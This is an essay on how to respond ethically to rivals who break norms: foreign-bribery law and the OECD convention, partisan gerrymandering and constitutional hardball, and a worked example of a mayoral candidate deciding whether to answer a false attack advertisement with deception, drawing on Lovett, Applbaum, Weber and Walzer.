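In the 1970s, more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials to win business. Firms from other rich countries faced no such law, and some could even deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. American companies complained that they were losing contracts. James Hines's *Forbidden Payment* (1995) found that American business activity in corrupt countries fell after the ban, although later researchers disagreed about the size of the effect.

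In 1988, instead of removing the handicap by repealing the law, Congress asked the president to seek an agreement with the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The result was the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, which obliges its members to make foreign bribery a crime. Members inspect one another's laws and enforcement and publish the results, but they can't fine a country that does too little.

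The convention left out some large exporters, including China and India. The contest model predicts that this could shift some bribery to firms from those countries as well as reduce it, since bribery is worth more against an honest competitor than against one that also bribes. Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky (2018) found, in surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam, that firms from member countries bribed less once the OECD's reviews became stricter. In a later study with Terrence Chapman and Scott Wolford, *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (2021), they found signs that firms from countries outside the convention bribed more. The researchers used indirect questions so that managers did not have to admit to a crime. Evidence from one country can't show how much of the worldwide reduction in bribery was offset by firms outside the convention.

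In February 2025, President Trump paused new enforcement of the American law, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage. Those companies had made the same argument before 1997, though by 2025 the law applied to many of their competitors too. Enforcement resumed in June under new guidelines, which required prosecutors to consider, among other things, whether bribery had deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete. In November 2025, Tigo Guatemala, a telecoms company with a foreign parent, agreed to pay about $118 million to settle a bribery case.

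The guidelines make the law restrain American firms less and target their foreign rivals more. Targeting rivals could discourage foreign companies from bribing, but other governments may doubt that the enforcement is impartial. Prosecutors in Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint anti-corruption task force in March 2025, and the three countries didn't respond to the pause by relaxing their own laws. A better measure than the number of American cases would be whether member countries start to prosecute mostly one another's companies and spare their own.

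### Taking the weapon away from both sides

Pozen uses the term "anti-hardball" for reforms that make constitutional hardball less likely from either side. His main example is giving a neutral body the power to draw districts. Another is giving Supreme Court justices 18-year terms and appointing a new one every two years, so that neither party gains from a well-timed death or retirement. These reforms don't rely on patience or trust. If neither party can redraw the map, both get 2.25 in the contest whatever they expect of each other, and neither can mistake the other's conduct for a violation.

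Redistricting commissions have to cover both sides, however. Pozen describes how voters in some states can force a commission on their legislature, but a commission in California alone leaves Texas free to gerrymander. Voters can also suspend a commission, as California's did in 2025. A national rule would avoid this, and the US Constitution lets Congress regulate House elections.

A party will support such a rule if it doubts that it would be the one able to use vice without it. Suppose that without a ban only one party can use vice, and a party thinks it has a probability p of being that party. It can expect 3p + (1 − p), which is less than the 2.25 it would get under a ban as long as p is below 62.5%. After an election like 2026, when safe seats fell and state governments changed hands, more politicians on both sides may be unsure enough to agree.

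News From The States (2026) reports in *Voting rights, anti-gerrymandering bills on Dem speaker-to-be's to-do list* that Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four fewer than they need to overcome Republican obstruction. Pozen argued that some anti-hardball reforms may be impossible without hardball, or a credible threat of it, because the side with the advantage has no other reason to negotiate. On this view, the new maps that Democrats are preparing in Maryland and New York could help bring about a national ban on gerrymandering. But he also warned that a party loses some of its leverage if it admits it is only bargaining. If Democrats keep announcing that they would rather not redraw maps, Republicans may wait for them to stop redrawing.

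Trigger clauses fall between a threat and a ban. Virginia's amendment was one, but it was written after Texas had acted, so it could punish but not deter. A state that wants to deter others has to pass its clause in advance and have a map ready. The wording also matters, because some triggers are easier to verify than others. A proposal in Washington State would let the legislature redraw if another state did so mid-decade without a court order, a condition anyone can check. A Colorado proposal, which the state supreme court kept off the ballot, relied on "substantial evidence" of "severe partisan imbalance" caused by other states' maps. Someone could conclude that almost any national map met that standard.

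| Design | What it needs | How its failure shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger clause | A violation anyone can recognise, and a reply that is strong enough and arrives before the next election | Rivals act anyway, both sides claim to be replying, or states with no part in the quarrel join in |
| Mutual pledge | Two rivals who each expect to gain, and a penalty that reaches their allies | The favoured side won't sign, or the tactic moves to something the pledge leaves out |
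| Anti-hardball reform | Authority over both sides, a neutral body, and protection against repeal | One side remains free, or the parties fight over who appoints the neutral body |

A ban can also fail by moving the contest to a different date. If Congress outlawed only mid-decade redrawing, legislatures would still draw new maps after the 2030 census, and they might gerrymander more aggressively than before because they would know their opponents could not respond until 2040. A law that prevented a repeat of the 2025 and 2026 redrawing could therefore leave voters with worse maps for all of the next decade, which is a good reason for Jeffries to insist on both halves of his proposal.

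## What an honest competitor may do against an unbound rival

Ruth and Martin are level in a race for mayor. A week before polling day, Martin's campaign starts running an advertisement claiming that Ruth, as a councillor, voted to close the town's only clinic. In fact she voted to keep it open. No regulator will rule before the vote, and Ruth is four points behind in the next poll. Her staff suggest four replies and guess how far each would close the gap.

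| Reply | Expected gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the council's minutes and call the advertisement false | 2 |
| Advertise Martin's real drink-driving conviction from 15 years ago | 1 |
| Promise a second clinic without saying how the town would pay for it | 1 |
| Accuse Martin, falsely, of taking a bribe from a builder | 5 |

According to these guesses, Ruth will lose by two points if she only corrects the record, lose by one if she also uses the conviction, and tie if she adds the vague promise. Only the lie would put her ahead. Better rules might have spared her this choice, but she has to campaign under the rules her town has.

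### Checking that the rival is unbound

Martin may not know that his advertisement is false. The council might have voted twice on the clinic, and a volunteer might have misread the minutes. Ruth can send him the minutes privately and give him until the next morning to withdraw the claim. This uses up one of her seven days. If he keeps running the advertisement, she will know the falsehood is deliberate.

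Parties find it harder to judge each other, because their quarrels go back decades. In *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* (2018), the law professors Fishkin and Pozen argued that Republicans in the United States had played constitutional hardball more often and more aggressively than Democrats since the mid-1990s. Their Republican examples include the government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, threats to default on the national debt under Barack Obama, and the Senate's refusal in 2016 to hold a hearing for Obama's Supreme Court nominee, Merrick Garland. They also listed Democratic examples. Senate Democrats blocked some of George W. Bush's judicial nominees by *filibuster* (prolonging debate to prevent a vote), and Obama suspended the deportation of large groups of immigrants after Congress failed to change the law.

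One of the few figures they could cite was the number of judicial nominees on whom senators filed motions to end a filibuster. It rose from fewer than one a year in the 40 years before Obama took office to more than seven a year between 2009 and 2013. This suggests that Republicans were obstructing more, but a nominee's supporters file these motions, so Democrats may also have become quicker to use them.

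Most of the argument is based on Fishkin and Pozen's reading of legal, academic and popular writing about political conflict. They admit that nobody has a neutral way to measure hardball, and that their own politics may make them notice Republican examples more. They found the difference between the parties clearest on the debt limit and voting restrictions, and smaller on nominations to the appeals courts.

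Their critic Bernstein (2018), in *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much*, agreed that Republicans had become more aggressive but doubted that they had outdone Democrats. He argued that if Congress passes a spending bill and the president vetoes it, the president is at least as responsible as Congress for the resulting shutdown. If refusing a president's terms does count as shutting down the government, he argued, congressional Democrats did it nine times under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush. He also gave examples from the Obama years, especially the nuclear agreement with Iran, which he thought Obama had reached by going around Congress.

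Fishkin and Pozen (2019), in *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball*, replied that Bernstein had confused reciprocity with symmetry, since both sides can play hardball while one plays it harder. In the shutdown that began in December 2018, Democrats repeatedly passed bills to reopen the government on terms the parties had already agreed on. Only President Donald Trump's side was using the shutdown to get something new. He refused to reopen the government without $5.7 billion for a border wall, and had said beforehand that he would be "proud to shut down the government".

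This test is useful because someone with no stake in the outcome can apply it. It also counts against Democrats, who shut down the government in January 2018 to get protection for immigrants who had arrived as children, though they gave in within three days. Bernstein shows that the list of examples depends on who compiles it, but he offers no count that makes the parties equal. He also concedes that Republican leaders openly welcomed the 1995 shutdown. The evidence for asymmetry is therefore fairly good for Congress and weaker for presidents. Fishkin and Pozen predicted that Democrats would become more aggressive without catching up. The redistricting of 2025 and 2026 fits that prediction, although some Democrats held back because of state commissions rather than scruples.

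Even if the claim is right, it describes an average over 25 years, so a Democrat can't infer from it whether the particular Republican she faces will keep an agreement.

### How both sides come to believe that the other began it

Republicans often trace the fight over judges to 1987, when Senate Democrats led a campaign that defeated Reagan's Supreme Court nominee, Robert Bork. Democrats are more likely to start with Garland. Bernstein compares Garland's case with that of Miguel Estrada, an appeals court nominee whom Democrats filibustered in 2003. Garland's case might be worse because the Supreme Court matters more, or Estrada's might be, because it came first and weakened the norm that could have protected Garland.

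Fishkin and Pozen cite Mark Tushnet, the legal scholar whose definition of constitutional hardball they build on, as observing that each side says the other broke the understanding first, so there was nothing left to break when its own turn came. In 2017, for example, each party could describe its move as a reply to the other's. Democrats filibustered Neil Gorsuch, Trump's nominee for the seat that Obama had tried to fill with Garland. Republicans responded by abolishing the filibuster for Supreme Court nominees, as Democrats had done for other nominees in 2013.

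Such a conflict can escalate even if both parties try to be fair. Suppose each party overestimates the harm its rival does by 20%, underestimates its own by 20%, and always answers with what it believes is equal harm. A breach that does 10 units of harm looks like 12 to the other party, which replies with what it believes is 12 but is actually 15. The first party sees this as 18 and answers with 22.5. By the fourth reply, a single response does more than 50 units of harm.

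In this example, a party that knew about the bias would stop the escalation by retaliating with only two thirds of what seemed fair. Politicians can't measure their own bias this precisely, but they can show the evidence to someone outside their party before they retaliate. Ruth could ask a retired councillor who supports neither candidate to read the minutes and watch the advertisement.

### What Martin's conduct releases Ruth from

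Suppose Martin ignores the minutes and keeps running his advertisement. Ruth may feel that the rules of honest campaigning no longer protect him. The philosopher Lovett gives the most developed argument for this kind of view in *The Ethics of Asymmetric Politics*, though he mainly discusses how parties justify policies and use power.

Lovett argues that in a healthy democracy, politicians should support a policy for reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, not because it helps their own party. Some philosophers explain this duty by the fact that the state forces people to obey its laws, but Lovett thinks this can't be the whole explanation. He points to real communities that had no state, where a ruling clan kept its position by threatening to withhold its religious rituals from anyone who displeased it. In such a community, a chief who fenced off common land for his own flock would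 still have acted wrongly, even though he threatened no one with violence.

Lovett bases the duty on "civic friendship". Civic friends care about one another's welfare, respect one another's judgement, and don't despise or try to dominate one another. He compares them to a married couple choosing a school. If one of them is not religious, the other shouldn't enrol their child in a Catholic school just to make the child Catholic, because that would ignore the partner's judgement on something they share. But someone who betrays a friend can no longer demand to be treated as one. Lovett argues that Republicans have lost that claim by sacrificing good government for advantage and by treating Democrats with contempt. In his view, Democrats may therefore support statehood for Washington, D.C., simply because it would bring them Senate seats.

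Lovett also argues that everyone has a claim not to live under the domination of others, and that this claim supports rules that let a Senate minority block bills. A party that tries to keep its opponents from voting weakens its own claim to that protection, and Lovett thinks its opponents then also have some reason to disobey the laws it makes. He adds that retaliation can be permissible but unwise, though he suspects that Democrats often should retaliate.

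Lovett's argument depends on the wrongdoing being mostly on one side. He writes that no academic work disputes his account of how American politics became polarised, but Bernstein disputes its claim that Republicans have used worse tactics. The figures Lovett cites on contempt have also converged. In 2019, 83% of Republicans felt coldly towards Democrats, and 79% of Democrats felt coldly towards Republicans. Lovett says that when both parties have broken the relationship, both have a duty to repair it. A party that relies on his argument should therefore keep checking whether the imbalance still exists.

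Ruth's more basic difficulty is that a false bribery story would wrong the builder, who has done nothing to her, and every voter who believed it. Lovett holds that people who continually lie can't complain when others lie to them, so Martin might have no right to complain about the story. But Lovett accepts that Democrats still have duties to people outside the Republican Party. He treats Republican voters differently, as accomplices who know, or should know, what they are supporting. The voters whom Martin's advertisement wins over can't be accomplices in that sense. They are Martin's victims too, because the advertisement works only on people who don't know it is false.

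Even within a party, some people are more complicit than others. Lovett cites a survey in which 30% of Republicans agreed that true patriots must resort to violence to save the country, so about 70% did not. He would reply that the others still voted for the party's candidates. But many of them may have been choosing what they saw as the lesser evil, and it is hard to see why they should lose their claim to hear the truth for that.

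Martin's conduct therefore releases Ruth only from duties she owes to him alone, so she still owes voters the truth. If the two had agreed to stop advertising on the final weekend, she may tell him the agreement is over. She needn't warn him privately before she criticises him again. If only courtesy has kept her from mentioning his conviction, she may now mention it.

### How far a good candidate may bend the truth

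Campaigns involve many tactics that fall short of lying, and a candidate who refuses all of them may lose to one who doesn't. Bagg and Tranvik compare elections with sport, business and the courts, where competition also rewards bad behaviour. An ethical businesswoman who finds that cheating pays should refuse to cheat and try to make it unprofitable, first by agreement with her competitors and then by lobbying for regulation. If that fails, she can close her business.

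They think an ethical candidate can't fully follow this advice, because a regulator with the power to silence or disqualify candidates would endanger free elections, and a good candidate who withdraws leaves office to someone worse. The first point is somewhat overstated, since South Australia's regulator relies mainly on asking for corrections. The second is more persuasive, because far more people suffer from a bad government than from a lost race.

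Without a referee, a norm survives only if politicians and voters enforce it themselves, so they must agree on what breaks it and be willing to punish their own side. Bagg and Tranvik consider five practices: lying, "bullshitting", pandering, mudslinging and deliberate ambiguity. They think people of different parties can agree only about blatant lies. A candidate should therefore not lie even where others get away with it, because lying would make the norm harder to revive. But she may sometimes be ambiguous, pander or sling mud. For example, a candidate who explains that better services mean higher taxes may lose to one who promises better services and lower taxes.

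They would have candidates hold most firmly to pluralism, the principle that opponents and their supporters are legitimate members of the political community. A candidate may attack her rival's policies, character and past, but she may not call him or his supporters enemies, ignore whole groups of citizens, or try to discourage his supporters from voting.

Bagg and Tranvik argue that this norm is easier to enforce than honesty. In 2012 the Republican presidential candidate, Mitt Romney, dismissed 47% of Americans as dependent on the government. In 2016 the Democratic candidate, Hillary Clinton, described many of Trump's supporters as a "basket of deplorables". Members of their own parties criticised them, and both backed away from their remarks. Obeying the norm may also put a candidate at less of a disadvantage than honesty does, since insulting voters can lose votes, while ambiguity has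 almost no drawbacks for a candidate.

Two examples are thin evidence, especially as both candidates had insulted people whose votes they might have wanted, so their allies may have worried more about losing the election than about pluralism. Bagg and Tranvik also cite an experiment by the political scientist Milan Svolik that supports his prediction that voters in a polarised country will be less willing to abandon a candidate who breaks democratic norms. That problem affects pluralism as much as honesty. "Demonising an opponent" is also hardly easier to define than "mudslinging". Bagg and Tranvik welcome arguments about what pluralism requires, but the more people disagree about it, the harder it will be to enforce.

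Their argument about the stakes is stronger. A vague promise may mislead voters in one election, but a politician who persuades his followers that the other party is an enemy may stop it from competing in the next one.

Fishkin and Pozen make a similar distinction between parties' tactics. They argue that aggressive tactics are not always wrong. In one of their cases, a Senate majority drops the custom that lets senators block judges from their home states. This may be unfair to the minority, but the custom did little for democracy. In the other, election officials remove people from the voter rolls by crudely matching names and birthdays, knowing that they will strike off many lawful voters who support the other party. They doubt that anyone could justify this second tactic. They think aggressive tactics are easiest to defend when they give the vote to people who ought to have it. Any party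 will be tempted to describe its own tactics that way, so it should also ask whether its opponents could still win the next election and undo what it has done.

### The case for strict honesty

Beerbohm (2016), in *The Ethics of Electioneering*, begins by observing that what candidates say to voters can end up in laws. According to Bagg and Tranvik, he argues that candidates ask for voters' trust whenever they state facts or make promises. Lawmakers have much more power than ordinary citizens, and this trust helps protect citizens from them. Beerbohm therefore rules out all five practices, not just lying.

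On this view, a rival's conduct makes little difference to what an honest candidate may do. Ruth makes her promises to voters, and Martin can't release her from them by lying to the same people. Suppose a nurse turns down a job in another town because Ruth has promised a second clinic. If Ruth never had a way to pay for the clinic, she has wronged the nurse, whatever Martin did.

Bagg and Tranvik reply that most voters have no firm opinion on most policies, so politicians hardly act as voters' agents to begin with, and ambiguity does little to change that. This is a good answer to the claim that vague campaigns make elections illegitimate, but it doesn't answer the nurse, who relied on one particular promise.

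Campaign strategists often defend deception by saying that everyone expects it. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) separates several claims of this kind from the stronger ones needed to excuse deception. Politicians may expect slander, and voters may expect deception, but neither group has consented to it, just as a train passenger who expects pickpockets has not given anyone permission to take his wallet. The rules of politics may also permit a deceptive advertisement without making it morally right.

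Another common excuse is that someone else will lie if I don't. Applbaum points out that the excuse would be much better if my refusal led others to lie even more viciously. Ruth can't claim this, since her telling the truth won't make Martin lie more.

Her campaign consultant might say that he is only doing his job. Applbaum answers with two imaginary countries. In Badland, people cheat one another for their own benefit, while in Roland everyone cheats on behalf of a client and is proud of serving the client faithfully. The victims suffer the same harm in both. A promise to a client can't justify wronging somebody else, just as a contract can't excuse a hired killer.

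Applbaum also argues that an act can be wrong even if allowing it isn't. A parliament may have good reason to leave lies about policy legal, since regulators make mistakes and may favour one party, but that gives Ruth no reason to lie.

Applbaum admits that his case depends partly on a view about morality in general. If all that matters is the total of benefits and harms, there is no deep objection to a deceptive practice whose benefits match its harms. He instead thinks that we owe each person we harm a justification they could reasonably accept. Ruth might tell a voter that she deceived him to keep a worse candidate out of office, but he could reasonably answer that the choice was his to make.

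The two standards give Ruth different advice about her staff's four suggestions, and about a fifth that someone raises late at night.

| Reply | Strict honesty | Bagg and Tranvik's standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the minutes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Advertise the old conviction | Doubtful, if the aim is only to blacken his name | Allowed |
| Promise a clinic without saying how to pay for it | Forbidden | Excusable if refusing could cost her the election |
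| Invent a bribe | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Warn Martin's supporters, truthfully, of long queues so that they stay at home | Not clearly forbidden | Forbidden |

Ruth's staff estimate that strict honesty leaves her two points behind, while Bagg and Tranvik's standard gets her a tie. But a poll of 1,000 people can easily be wrong about the gap between two candidates by six points, so her staff can't know that she is behind, let alone that a tactic worth one point will decide the result. Candidates who say they had no choice but to deceive voters usually claim to know more than they could have. The estimates also come from people whose jobs may depend on her winning.

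Ruth should publish the minutes at once, in the places where Martin is advertising. His conviction is real, but it is old and is weak evidence of how he would govern, so she would do better to ask publicly why he kept running a claim after seeing it was false. That also attacks his character, but on a matter voters need to judge. She can make the clinic promise honest by adding that it may require higher taxes and that she will publish the cost before the council votes. She may then gain less than the single point her staff expected, and she may lose. She shouldn't invent the bribe, even if she is sure it would win her the election.

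### What she owes afterwards

Telling a candidate to accept defeat may seem too easy when other people will have to live with the winner. The German sociologist Max Weber raised this problem in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. Under an "ethic of conviction," a person does what is right and leaves the results to God, while under an "ethic of responsibility," she has to answer for the foreseeable results of what she does. If Martin would ruin the town, Ruth can't excuse herself by saying that she did nothing wrong.

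Weber's ethic doesn't automatically favour lying, however. The foreseeable results of a successful lie include a more cynical public and a rival who feels entitled to tell a bigger one. Weber also admired the mature politician who takes consequences seriously but at some point says "Here I stand; I can do no other," as Martin Luther supposedly did.

The American philosopher Michael Walzer asked what such a politician owes after crossing the line. In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), he described a decent candidate who can win only by promising school building contracts to a corrupt local party boss. Walzer thought the candidate might be right to make the deal but would still be guilty of doing wrong. Machiavelli wrote that a prince has to learn how not to be good, but Walzer also wanted the politician to feel guilty about it. Voters should prefer a candidate who hates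 making such deals, because one who doesn't mind them will make them even when he doesn't have to.

Critics find this contradictory. If making the deal was the best thing the candidate could do, they say, he did nothing wrong and has no reason to feel guilty. One reply is that someone can act rightly and still owe something to another person. A driver who breaks a neighbour's gate to get an injured child to hospital has done the right thing, but she owes the neighbour a new gate. Similarly, voters whom a politician deceives for a good cause still have a claim against her. This explains why she owes them something, but not why she would be guilty in the sense Walzer had in mind.

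Walzer objected that Weber's politician suffers only in private, so nobody else decides his punishment. He preferred the revolutionaries in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who believe their killings are justified and are prepared to die for them. Politicians rarely face anything comparable. If Ruth could lie, win, apologise and serve a full term, the apology would be a small penalty compared with the office she gained. A politician who thinks a deception is necessary should ask whether she would still go through with it if she had to confess before taking office and let voters choose again. If she wouldn't, she is counting on escaping punishment.

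The politician who was wronged has obligations too. Lovett argues that people can walk away from a friend who betrays them, but citizens have to go on governing a country together. They must therefore let an offender repair the relationship, though they needn't do the repairing themselves. The offender must at least stop the offending conduct, and Lovett is unsure whether he must also apologise. If Martin withdraws his claim after the election and campaigns honestly next time, Ruth should restore the courtesies she suspended.

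If Ruth wins, she will be able to change the conditions that made Martin's lie worthwhile. Bagg and Tranvik think ethical competitors have a duty to do this, and it is easiest to neglect just after winning. She could propose that the town's candidates sign an agreement to correct false advertisements within a day, with a penalty that would also apply to her own campaign. If she did promise the clinic without saying how to pay for it, she should publish the cost in her first month, before anyone else turns down a job because of the promise.
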